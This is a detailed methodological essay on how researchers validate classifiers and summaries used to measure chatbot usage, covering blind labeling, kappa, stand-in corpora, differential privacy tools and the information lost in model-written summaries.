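Daepp and Slaughter labeled their test conversations without seeing the classifier's answers, a method called blind labeling. Reviewers work faster when they see the model's label and judge whether it is acceptable. This also nearly always makes the results look better, partly because people lean toward a suggestion they have seen. Annotators who get AI suggestions also agree more with one another, so high agreement among reviewers who all saw the same label is weak evidence that the label is right.

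Checking whether a label is acceptable is also a looser test than blind labeling. Suppose that of 100 conversations, 40 are clearly Asking, 40 are clearly Doing, and 20 could reasonably be either. The share labeled Doing is 60% if a classifier puts all 20 doubtful cases there, and 40% if it puts them all under Asking. A fair-minded reviewer would accept every label in both cases, so a 100% acceptance rate is compatible with two published figures that differ by 20 points. Blind labelers would have to pick one answer for each doubtful case, so they would disagree with both classifiers on some of them, and the counts would show which way each classifier leans.

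A blind check can give much less favorable results, as in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). The study used a model to classify 177,436 tools that AI agents can call, for example to search for tickets or send cryptocurrency. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers. In the reported validation, a human labeled servers blind and matched the model on 78% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32. Those two numbers imply that chance agreement was about 68%. If there were two categories, and the human and the model used each at the same rate, both would have put about 80% of the servers in the more common one. A person who gave every server that label without looking at it would then have matched the model on about 80%, slightly more than the human labeler did.

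The 78% agreement still has some value. The model and the human may well have agreed about the typical servers, and if their errors cancelled out, the overall shares could be close to right. But when most items fall into one category, the interesting claims tend to be about the other categories, and a kappa of 0.32 suggests that the labels for those are unreliable. Labelers may also have disagreed about which tool to go by when a server contained several different ones.

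Blind checks are hard to run when the labels are open-ended. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) studied which values come up in real conversations with Claude and arranged them in a hierarchy. Two careful readers working blind might call the same value "honesty" and "transparency", and a strict comparison would count this as a disagreement. Showing reviewers the model's answer avoids this problem, but they can then catch only the values it wrongly named. They don't look for values the model left out, so their review can't confirm how common a value is. One workable compromise is to have people list the values blind, then match their list with the model's by meaning and count what each list lacks.

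### Working out who is wrong

Validation studies usually count every disagreement with human labels as a mistake by the classifier, and often it is. The Thoughtful Technologist reviewer tried OpenAI's work prompt on a made-up conversation that was entirely about work until a casual last message, which the classifier labeled as not part of work. Under the published prompt, the classifier should judge the last message in the context of the earlier ones, so most people reading the prompt would probably count a "thanks" that closes an exchange about a work report as part of work. The reviewer worried that the whole thread would be misclassified, but OpenAI's study labels single messages. When the definition is clear and people agree about what it means, researchers can reword the prompt or switch models and test again.

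Human labels are sometimes wrong, and their errors can make an accurate classifier look inaccurate. Suppose a classifier finds all 20 housing disputes in 1,000 conversations, with no false positives. A human labeler misses 5 of the 20 and wrongly marks 10 other conversations. Measured against the human's labels, the classifier appears to have 5 false positives and 10 missed cases, a kappa of 0.66, and a rate that is a fifth too low. If researchers adjusted the rate to match those labels, they would change it from the correct 2% to 2.5%. A person's false positives, like a classifier's, distort the estimated rate more when the property is rarer.

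Even careful labelers may lack information that only the user has. An outsider can't tell from the tenant's "make it firmer" whether she is writing for herself or for a client. *Authors Should Annotate* (2025) describes a way to ask the user instead. A small model monitors the messages people send to a chatbot. When it detects one relevant to a given topic, it shows the user a short question about it in the chat. In one example, the user wants to switch to a new health insurance provider that covers dental care. Only the user knows whether they have already decided to leave their current insurer.

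When a model asks users about their own messages, it only asks about those it recognizes as relevant, so the answers can't reveal the relevant messages it missed. Some users will ignore the question, and they may differ from the ones who answer. Users are the best judges of their own purpose, but not of everything. For example, someone experiencing a delusion is a poor judge of whether a conversation shows signs of one.

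In other cases nobody is wrong, because the definitions don't settle the answer, however careful the labelers are. The Thoughtful Technologist review gives the example "Could you tell me how this email should look more professional?" The classifier labeled it Asking, but the reviewer thinks it is Doing because the user wants output. The user literally asks for advice, which would be Asking under OpenAI's definitions, but quite possibly hopes to get a rewritten email, which would be Doing. The same problem arises when labelers have to guess whether a speaker is an adult. A remark about driving to school is good evidence of adulthood in a country where only adults may drive, but poor evidence in one where teenagers can.

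Having the same people label the same conversations again a few weeks later helps to tell carelessness from real differences of interpretation. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each person gives the same answers as before and they still disagree with each other, they are reading the definition differently.

### Keeping disagreement or settling it

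Some researchers want to keep the disagreements between annotators. They argue that a majority vote discards information, since a conversation that two of three people call a dispute gets the same label as one that all three do. A classifier that goes against a two-to-one vote then gets the same penalty as one that calls a conversation about a recipe a dispute. Disagreements can also show what a label measures. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* examined the conversations its model had labeled "incomplete" and found that many had no concrete task to complete, such as those where the user had typed only "Hi". The paper therefore treats the label with caution, as a rough sign of whether the user had a concrete task at all. If it had only taken a majority vote and reported a kappa, readers might have mistaken the published figure for a measure of how often the chatbot fails.

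There are three arguments for adjudication, in which labelers discuss each disagreement or a senior colleague decides it. First, a percentage requires a definition of what is being counted. Someone has to decide whether a polite letter about a scratched floor is a dispute, and it is better for the researchers to do this openly than to leave it to the classifier in each conversation. Second, many disagreements are just labeling mistakes, which shouldn't be preserved as differences of opinion. Third, the statistical methods that correct a measured rate need reference labels that are as close to the truth as possible.

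Adjudication can make labels seem more certain than they are, however. People who work together and talk through their disagreements come to agree, but another team with its own habits may label the same texts differently. A high kappa within one team may reflect shared conventions that nobody wrote down, and a classifier given only the written definition can't follow them. Daepp and Slaughter reduced this risk by measuring agreement on new conversations, not on the ones they had discussed and used to improve the classifier.

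Researchers can combine the two approaches by adjudicating the slips and the cases that the definition covers, and reporting the rest as a range. Suppose three people read 1,000 conversations and correct their slips. All three see a housing dispute in 80 of them, and at least one does in 150. The true rate is between 8% and 15%, depending on how strictly one reads the definition, so researchers can't show that a classifier's estimate of 12.5% is wrong. Labeling ten thousand more conversations would hardly narrow that range, but a sharper definition would, for example one that counts the tenant's letter only if her landlord has already refused to return the deposit.

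## Checking a classifier when researchers may not read the conversations

Reference labels depend on people reading conversations, but in the largest studies the researchers may publish percentages without having read any. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images without looking at any of the images or prompts. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, used 15 million de-identified interactions to describe how people use Google's AI products.

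Privacy is the main obstacle to checking a classifier, and Tamkin and colleagues add that reviewers would have to read repetitive and sometimes distressing material. Researchers therefore estimate the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on something other than a random sample of the corpus. The size of the corpus is not an obstacle, since a few hundred conversations are enough for a common category.

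### Invented conversations with known labels

If a model writes the test conversations on assigned topics, the researchers know what each one is supposed to be about. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio this way in December 2024, when it ran on Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment". A version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals then invented narrower subcategories and wrote user messages for each, randomly varying the length, tone and language. Claude then continued each conversation as if a real user had started it. The result was 19,476 conversations in 15 languages.

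Clio summarized conversations that had been written to fit 20 categories and grouped the summaries as it would with real conversations. The researchers then had it assign each whole group to the best-fitting of the original categories. This placed 94% of the conversations in the category they had been written for, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Tamkin and colleagues repeated the test on 19,488 invented conversations about 18 inappropriate or unethical topics, such as drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, and accuracy fell to 84%. They think Claude's evasiveness made Clio worse at handling these topics and made the invented conversations poorer. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. This explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't show how much of the 16% error came from Clio and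 how much from the test.

Invented conversations are useful for testing whether the stages of a pipeline work together on clean material, but real material is messier. A model that writes a message for one subcategory won't produce anything like the tenant's conversation, with a dinner question added to a dispute about a deposit. The test also supplied the right list of categories. When Clio built its own categories from the same data, most were sensible, but many of the geopolitics questions ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", so a reader couldn't tell from the title how common geopolitics was.

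### What 94% accuracy means for a rare category

If the 20 categories are equally large and the errors are spread evenly, each category keeps 94% of its own conversations (its TPR) and wrongly receives 0.06 / 19, or about 0.32%, of all the others (its FPR). Putting these values into the formula for the measured rate gives the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the measured rates for the test on concerning topics, where the FPR is 0.16 / 17, or about 0.94%.

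| True share of the corpus | Measured share at 94% accuracy, 20 categories | Measured share at 84% accuracy, 18 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.1% | 17.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1.25% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

In the 20-category test, errors cancel exactly at a true share of 5%, so every category would come out at the right size even though about one conversation in 17 is in the wrong category. Tamkin and colleagues show that the reconstructed distribution of topics closely follows the original, but with similar-sized categories it would do so even if accuracy were much lower. The same tool would measure a topic that makes up 0.1% of real traffic at four times its true size.

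The categories in the test may not have been exactly equal in size. Requests for advice on academic cheating, for example, made up 763 of the 19,488 concerning conversations, or 3.9%, where an even split would give 5.6%. Even so, 3.9% is far more than the share most types of harmful request would have in ordinary traffic.

The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. Suppose a topic with a true share of 0.1% closely resembles one with a share of 10%, and the classifier mislabels 2% of the larger topic's conversations as the smaller one. The smaller topic's measured share is then about 0.3%, while an equally rare topic without a similar neighbor might be measured almost correctly. Correcting for this requires a full table of how often each category is mistaken for each of the others, not just a single accuracy figure.

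The test set for concerning topics contained no ordinary conversations, so its errors are confusions between one kind of harm and another. In real traffic, most false positives would come from harmless conversations, such as a chemistry student's question that resembles a request about making drugs. The FPR for harmless conversations could be much lower than 0.94%, since few of them resemble extremism, but the test didn't measure it. Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviors.

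### Public conversations as a stand-in

Public chat logs are messier than invented conversations, and anyone may read them, so OpenAI's usage study tested its classifiers on WildChat. This approach assumes that a classifier has the same true and false positive rates on the private corpus as on the public one. That assumption can fail even if the classifier treats each kind of conversation the same way in both corpora, because its overall false positive rate depends on how common each kind is.

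Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare Claude's traffic with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a corpus from a website where people compare chatbots, and found that the mix of conversations differed. Coding was popular in all three, at 15% to 25% of conversations. But WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up most of a top-level group titled "Generate diverse digital content and marketing materials". LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which people tested the limits of the models, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. On Claude, the largest categories were web and mobile app development, with over 10% of conversations, and various kinds of writing, research and education, with 6% to 10% each.

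Differences between a stand-in corpus and the private one may not matter much for a classifier that identifies coding, but they could matter a great deal for one that identifies work. Suppose a work classifier correctly labels 90% of work messages in any corpus. Among non-work messages, it wrongly labels 30% of image-prompt requests as work, because they read like a designer's brief, and 3% of everything else. Its false positive rate is 8.4% in a stand-in corpus where image prompts make up 20% of non-work messages, and about 3.3% in a private corpus where they make up 1%.

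If 30% of the private messages are really about work, the classifier labels 29.3% of them as work-related, an error of 0.7 points. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the false positive rate from the stand-in corpus lowers the estimate to 25.6%, which increases the error to 4.4 points.

The researcher could avoid this by measuring the FPR separately for image prompts and for other messages, then weighting the two by their shares in the private corpus. With the numbers above, this gives the right FPR. But the private shares also come from a classifier, and weighting doesn't help with kinds of conversation that are missing from the stand-in. OpenAI expects WildChat to underrepresent sensitive uses, so a classifier for self-harm or medical problems would have few relevant test conversations. WildChat's transcripts are also from 2023 and 2024, before chatbots could do much of what people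 now use them for.

The assumption is harder to justify for Google's image study. Tucker-Ray and colleagues note that their techniques have been validated only on public datasets, and that they can't read the conversations to check the results. The main public test of their tool used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of text chats, but the meaning of an image request may lie in the pictures. In their example, a user uploads a photo of a dog and one of a world leader and types "make this look like this". A classifier that reads only the text can't tell whether the request involves a person, a style or a kind of lighting.

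For this reason, the researchers treat their figures as directional and, to an extent, as a ranking. This is reasonable for large differences, such as that between including people, found in nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral images, and asking for a meme format, one of the rarest features. It is less reasonable for ranking countries by rare features. Among the ten countries with the highest rates of meme-format requests, the rates range from 0.7% in Pakistan and the United States to 0.4% in Brazil. A false positive rate of 0.3% would account for between two fifths and three quarters of each of these figures, and small differences in that rate between countries could reorder the list.

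### Conversations that someone may read

A small number of Anthropic employees can read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy or auditing safety systems. Staff used this access to review Clio's summaries and groups and to test a "concern score", Claude's rating from 1 to 5 of how harmful a conversation might be. People and Claude rated the same 200 conversations, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84.

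Spearman's correlation measures whether two raters put items in the same order. It is 1 if the order is identical, however different the scores are. Suppose a person rates 2% of conversations as 4 or 5 and another 5% as 3, and a model rates everything one point higher, capped at 5. The order is almost unchanged, so the correlation would be close to 1. But if a study counts conversations rated 4 or higher, it would get 2% from the person's ratings and 7% from the model's.

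The 200 conversations were also far from typical, because Anthropic's safety systems had flagged half of them as potentially harmful. This gave the raters a wide range of cases to rank. In a random sample, most conversations would be harmless, and the correlation would probably be lower because it would depend on fine distinctions among them.

Tamkin and colleagues chose a rank correlation because they meant to use the scores for comparisons. They then treated the scores as the truth when they looked for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of conversations, the average concern score and the share flagged by the classifiers had a Pearson correlation of 0.71. The disagreements led the researchers to job applications and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics that the classifiers had wrongly flagged. A person can recognize these mistakes from a description of the group. But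 the score and the classifiers could both have missed the same harm where they agreed.

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier on feedback conversations, which are not a random sample. Users decide which conversations enter this set, and they gave a thumbs up more often than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A test set with many thumbs-up conversations therefore has many cases where the user liked being told what to think, and the classifier may not do as well on cases where the user objected.

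Users can also agree to share entire histories. Researchers can then label a sample of the same conversations they count, so they don't need the transfer assumption. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and one of them labeled about 50 donated conversations per country without seeing the model's answers. They report an accuracy of 88% and a kappa of 0.82 for distinguishing work, coursework and personal use. The same check showed that the model overcounted Expressing, so they call its measured rate a noisy upper bound. A company that tested its classifier only on clear, invented examples might have missed this error.

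Researchers can check sensitive topics this way too. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people opted in to sharing their ChatGPT or Gemini histories for payment through a data company, Measure Protocol. Authorized members of the research team could use the raw text of conversations about finance and health for annotation and validation. But people will tend to hold back the conversations that embarrass them most. If a company applied error rates from donated histories to its own traffic, it would again be relying on the transfer assumption, which would be weakest for the most sensitive labels.

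A check can be weak even when researchers may read every conversation. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four trained annotators labeled 12,980 conversation records by customer intent and retail product. That averages only 83 records for each of the 156 detailed intents. Only one annotator labeled each record, so when the annotator and the model disagree, there is no second human label to help decide which is wrong. The researchers also balanced the sample across the major categories, so the overall accuracy, as with Clio's invented conversations, doesn't apply directly to traffic in which some categories are rare.

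### What formal privacy guarantees cost

Clio's privacy measures may work well, but nobody can prove that they always will. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a mathematical guarantee. Take any two corpora D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible published results. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ

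Under differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation barely changes the probability of any result, so the result reveals very little about that conversation. A smaller ε means stricter privacy. When δ is zero, the probabilities of a result with and without the conversation can differ by a factor of up to about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, and up to about 22,000 if ε is 10.

Such procedures add random noise. For a single published count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 / ε, which is 14 conversations at an ε of 0.1. That much noise barely affects a count of 20,000 but makes a count of 20 unreliable. Because the noise averages zero and has a known standard deviation, researchers can include it in their margin of error. The procedures do not correct labeling errors in the original count.

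Noise does much more harm when a tool has to build its own categories. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google and later used by Tucker-Ray and colleagues, is a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It adds noise when it places the centers of the groups of conversations and when it estimates the groups' sizes. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the tool adds noise to the keyword counts. A model writes a title for each group from its most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversations.

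Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The table gives the share of the simplified Clio's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries, how similar in meaning Urania's summaries were to the nearest one from the simplified Clio (1 is identical), and how often a model that saw both summaries of a conversation preferred Urania's.

| ε for grouping (ε for keywords is half as large) | Topics covered | Similarity to nearest summary | Model preferred Urania's summary |
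|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% | 0.759 | not reported |
| 10 | 72.3% | 0.750 | 62% |
| 8 | 46.1% | 0.749 | 65% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 0.748 | 69% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.774 | 64% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at an ε of 10 to about 300 at an ε of 2. When ε dropped from 10 to 8, Urania lost only 11% of its groups but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't determine which. Coverage here means agreement with another automated tool, which also makes mistakes, so the coverage percentages are not accuracy rates. Even so, that tool's mistakes are unlikely to explain a drop from 91% to 8%.

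When a topic disappears, its conversations may join the nearest remaining group and inflate that group's percentage. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Tucker-Ray and colleagues used an ε of at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in this test. Their corpus was much larger, averaging roughly 2,600 conversations per group compared with about 150 for the simplified Clio, and noise affects larger groups less. They also sampled conversations at random, which allows less noise for the same privacy guarantee. So neither the losses in the table nor the better results at milder settings carry over directly to their study. Noise affects most of the percentages in the image study less than it affects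 the groups, because the percentages come from fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user asked to remove an object. Even so, the researchers found that noise ruled out precise comparisons of prompt length or complexity across categories.

Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, also at Google, confirmed in *CALLIOPE* (2026) that Urania's quality drops quickly under strict privacy. Their own tool collects keywords instead of placing conversations in a numerical space. It adds noise to the keyword counts, keeps only the keywords that are frequent enough, and has a model propose topics from them. A model then assigns each conversation's summary to a topic. Under strict privacy few keywords remain, and the model relies on its general knowledge of what people talk about. The resulting topics are coherent but may leave out unexpected uses, which are the main thing researchers hope to find by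 grouping conversations.

### When the same model writes, labels and judges

The last column of the Urania table comes from a model judge and hardly reflects the loss of topics. The judge preferred Urania's summaries 64% of the time even when they covered only 7.8% of the topics. When a model scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both tools averaged below 1.4, so the judge was choosing between very poor summaries. Both tools used the same model to write their summaries, so the judge wasn't simply favoring its own writing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the private summaries may sometimes be more concise and focused, but also that human readers might be better at noticing the lost detail. Tucker-Ray and colleagues later cited the result as a sign of Urania's quality and described the judges only as "evaluators".

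In Clio's test on invented conversations, Claude wrote the conversations, summarized them, named the groups and assigned the groups to categories. The labels were "known" only in that Claude had been told what to write. If Claude treats every formal letter as business correspondence, it will include letters from tenants to landlords when asked to invent conversations in that category. It will then label those letters as business correspondence too. The test would count these labels as correct, although most people would call them mistakes.

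Tamkin and colleagues argue that a test of the whole pipeline can reveal errors that build on one another from step to step. For example, it can reveal that a summary dropped a detail the grouping needs. But it can't reveal a misreading that the person who wrote the test shares with the pipeline. Using a second model as an auditor has the same weakness. If a classifier mislabels 6% of conversations and the auditor misses a tenth of those mistakes, 0.6% of conversations are mislabeled without anyone noticing. If the auditor misreads the same conversations in the same way, the figure is 6%.

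Clio uses a model to audit privacy, but not the accuracy of the labels. The auditor rates text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and ratings below 3 count as private. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples. The 607 harmless ones came from real group descriptions, and they made the 630 private ones by inserting fictional details into harmless descriptions, with models and by hand. The auditor classified 98% of the examples correctly. It then rated about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations as private, 1.5% of their summaries, and none of the final group descriptions.

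An accuracy of 98% on 1,237 examples means about 25 errors. If the auditor were wrong equally often on private and harmless examples, its false positive rate would be 2%, and it would flag about 100 of 5,000 harmless summaries. It flagged only about 75 summaries in all. So either most of its test errors were missed cases, in which case it missed up to 4% of the private examples, or it behaves differently on real summaries than on the test. Either way, the 98% can't be assumed to hold for the corpus. Even a perfect privacy auditor would not show whether the labels are right.

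Tamkin and colleagues backed up their automated tests with human review and describe Clio's results as a starting point that needs further validation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be biased when it judges descriptions it wrote itself, so they repeated their comparison with models from other developers (DeepSeek, Qwen and Phi-4) and with human raters. They also used tests with right answers, in which the judge must spot the one conversation that doesn't belong to a group or match conversations to their group's description. These tests depend less on the judge's preferences, although a judge that interprets conversations the way the description-writing model does will still have an advantage.

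CALLIOPE outperformed Urania in the side-by-side comparisons. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text and may share some misreadings, so the human ratings are the stronger evidence. However, the human raters compared the tools on three public datasets of short requests, such as questions to a bank's customer service, and most of these texts probably contained little that a summary could leave out.

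## What is lost when conversations are summarized before they are labeled

Clio groups conversations using only a one- or two-sentence summary of each, so the grouping cannot reflect anything the summary leaves out. The same limit applies to any label a model assigns from a summary. If the summaries keep the evidence of a housing dispute in only 70% of the conversations that contain one, even a perfect classifier can find only about 70% of the disputes. A classifier that finds 80% of the disputes still evident in the summaries would have a true positive rate of 56% across all the conversations that contain one.

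Summarizing also has benefits. Liu and colleagues explain that summaries bring together conversations with similar content but different structure, such as a two-line question and a forty-message exchange about the same rental deposit. The embedding model Clio used in 2024 also cuts off input after a few hundred words by default, so it would have ignored most of a long transcript.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, of which $45 was for summarizing. That is a strong reason to summarize with a small model, and they used Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family.

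### How the question shapes the summary

Clio's prompt contains a conversation and one question about it, and asks for an answer in English of at most two sentences. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the choice of question influences which conversations end up close together. The tenant who wanted her deposit back could have very different neighbors:

| Question | Likely summary | Likely neighbors |
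|---|---|---|
| What task is the model asked to perform? | Draft and revise a formal letter | Complaints to airlines, cover letters |
| What is the overall topic? | Recovering a rental deposit | Questions about leases, with no letter involved |
| What is the user's prompting style? | Gives short corrections one at a time | A programmer who asks for one fix after another |

All three summaries are accurate. But a report that groups by task might have no housing category, while one that groups by topic would count the tenant under housing.

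The questions about tasks and requests are also worded as if each conversation had only one of each. For requests, the prompt starts the model's answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". A conversation about a deposit and a dinner has no overall request, so the model has to fit both into one sentence or leave one out.

Clio's model reads the full conversation rather than a summary when it gives a concern score, and it did the same in 2024 when it answered a yes-or-no question about whether a conversation related to US politics. Percentages from such questions aren't affected by what summaries leave out, although a model can still overlook something in a long transcript.

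Another option is to write several summaries of the same text, each covering a different aspect. *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* (2025) describes training a separate model on each kind of summary and comparing the predictions to find out how much the information differs. Studies of chatbot use could compare labels from different summaries in the same way.

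### Omission, invention, flattening and removal

Most obviously, a summary can leave out details that the labeler needs. In an example from WildChat that Tamkin and colleagues published, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' disputes with England, which ended with "(1 Point)". The summary describes a request to answer multiple-choice questions about colonial history. It omits the point value, the clearest sign that the user was taking a graded quiz. Clio then placed the conversation in a group for answering *or creating* multiple-choice questions, which can't be used to estimate cheating because it could also contain teachers writing quizzes.

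A summary can also add or change information. The summary of the WildChat question about what is "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" names time, money and rights, none of which the user's message mentions. They probably came from the chatbot's reply. This mistake is harmless, but if a chatbot added a warning about self-harm to its answer, the same kind of mistake could make the summary include self-harm in the user's request.

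A summary can flatten a conversation, keeping its subject but losing its tone or intent. A Roblox player asked why his crew would want to play ranked matches against top crews, and mocked the standard answer by writing it as "sKiLl ImPrOvEmEnT". In the summary, he politely asks for reasons "beyond just generic skill improvement". The change would not affect a count of gaming questions, but a study of how often users are irritated with the chatbot would lose the evidence of his irritation. Tamkin and colleagues list sarcasm and slang among the things their summaries may miss.

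The last kind of loss is deliberate. Clio prompts the model to leave out all proper nouns and any identifying details, such as names and locations.

### What Anthropic's staff found

Anthropic staff reviewed the 200 conversations from the concern-score test, half random and half flagged, and judged whether each summary "accurately reflects the exchange". They found the summaries accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones.

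Tamkin and colleagues also give a combined figure of 96%, but the 93% is more relevant to ordinary traffic, where flagged conversations are much rarer than in the test. With seven errors in 100 conversations, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The two halves differ by five conversations, which could easily be chance.

The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. The error rate for these conversations could therefore be much higher than the overall 7%. If they made up a fifth of the random sample and accounted for all seven errors, 35% of them had a faulty summary.

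When a conversation contained a harmful request, the model typically focused on that request and left out others. The prompt encourages this by telling the model that monitoring requires it to be specific about potentially harmful conversations. A safety team would want this focus, but it can distort percentages calculated from the summaries.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a harmful request and another 100 contain a cooking question. In each set, 40 conversations are about nothing else, and 60 are mainly about other things. The summaries always include the harmful request, but they include the cooking question for only 15 of the 60 mixed conversations.

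| | Conversations that contain it | Conversations mainly about it | Summaries that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Cooking question | 1% | 0.4% | 0.55% |

Harmful requests now look almost twice as common as cooking questions, although they are equally common. The 1% figure is correct as the share of conversations that contain a harmful request, but it is two and a half times too high as the share of conversations mainly about something harmful, which is how readers of a chart of "top uses" will probably understand it. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how often the model favored the harmful request, and their sample contained only about nine faulty summaries, so the real size of the effect is unknown.

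### Experiments with dialogue summaries

Other researchers have examined model-written summaries much more strictly. Of their tests, *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a usage study because it used conversations between people and an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a one-paragraph summary of each of 192 conversations, which ran from 4 to 20 turns, and two trained annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error.

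In one study, 70.3% of the summaries contained at least one addition or distortion, and 29.7% skipped at least one turn. Most of the skipped turns were in the middle of the conversation. If someone brings up a divorce halfway through an hour of work on a spreadsheet, the summary may well leave it out.

This 70.3% is compatible with the 7% error rate that Anthropic's staff found. Ramnath and colleagues counted any mistake in a summary of up to nine sentences, even two turns in the wrong order, which would rarely change a topic label. Anthropic's reviewers judged a much shorter text as a whole. Neither figure is the share of conversations that end up with the wrong label.

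In 20.8% of cases, the summary presented a speaker's claim as fact, an error that matters more for studies of chatbots than for most other uses of summaries. Suppose a user writes that his neighbors are spying on him through the walls and asks how to stop them. If the summary describes a man whose neighbors are spying on him and who wants to protect his privacy, a classifier for signs of delusion would receive what looks like an ordinary question about home security.

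Ramnath and colleagues also tested whether models can find these errors. For summaries that changed the meaning of what someone had said, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 55%, and three other models reached between 48% and 52%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on summaries with the error and on summaries without it, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 did much better on skipped turns, reaching 83%. A company that uses a model to audit its summaries could therefore catch many omissions but still miss most changes of meaning.

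In the largest of these experiments, omission is a bigger problem than unsupported statements. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations. These included daily chats, doctor's visits and meetings, but none were with a chatbot. A model listed the key facts in each conversation, and people decided the doubtful cases. Another model then checked how many of the key facts each summary contained and how many of the summary's statements the conversation supported.

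| Summarizing model | Statements supported | Key facts kept, all settings | Key facts kept, daily chats | Key facts kept, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 81.7% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 59.6% | 74.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 49.7% | 68.9% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 93.4% | 42.6% | 56.9% | 20.9% |

GPT-4o-mini was as accurate as GPT-5 in what it wrote, but it left out half of the key facts. The meetings were almost 50 times as long as the daily chats, and the smaller models left out most of the key facts in them. Newer models probably omit less, but researchers who summarize millions of conversations will keep leaning toward small models because of the cost. But a summary in a usage study is used to answer only one question, so it can omit most facts if it keeps the one that answers it.

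Summaries leave out more when the source text contains errors. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries of phone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, using either correct English transcripts or automatic transcriptions and translations that contained many errors. With the flawed text, the summaries became more generic and the share of important facts they included fell by almost half, though more than 90% of their statements were still true to the call.

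A reviewer asked whether a summary is accurate would probably approve a generic one. But a grouping tool would tend to put that summary in a broad group, so the counts for specific uses would be too low and those for vague categories too high. This could happen to conversations in which users dictate their messages or type in fragments.

### What privacy rules remove

The privacy auditor rated about 10% of raw conversations as containing private information, compared with 1.5% of summaries. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly as anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

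Details that identify people often also explain why they are writing. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his brother, the priest in a small village, has started drinking again, and that he can't talk to anyone there about it. A good summary under Clio's rules might be that the user wants advice on supporting a relative with a drinking problem. The count of conversations about alcohol problems would still be right, but a study of why people confide in chatbots would lose the man's reason for doing so.

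The ban on proper nouns also covers names that identify nobody, such as Prozac, Ramadan and Alcoholics Anonymous. The model sometimes breaks the ban, as in the published example summaries that mention Minecraft and England. As a result, a group about one video game may survive while conversations about a particular antidepressant end up in a broader group about medication. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide some discussions of public figures or organizations.

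These losses are probably larger for conversations about health, family or a conflict at work than for conversations about code, which have few private details to remove. Researchers who study personal topics can avoid part of the problem by asking closed questions, such as whether the user mentions having nobody else to talk to. A yes or no reveals very little about the person, and Clio's prompt leaves out the privacy instructions when the answer isn't open-ended.

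### From summaries to groups

Anthropic's staff also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. The mistakes were often subtle, such as placing a request to analyze a stock in a group about business case studies. If errors in summarizing and grouping are independent, about 10% of ordinary conversations have a faulty summary, a doubtful group or both (1 − 0.93 × 0.97).

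The 3% covers only conversations that are in a group but don't belong there. Suppose a group about rental disputes has 1,000 conversations, and 970 of them belong there. Another 400 rental disputes are in other groups. The group easily passes the review, but it contains only 71% of the rental disputes.

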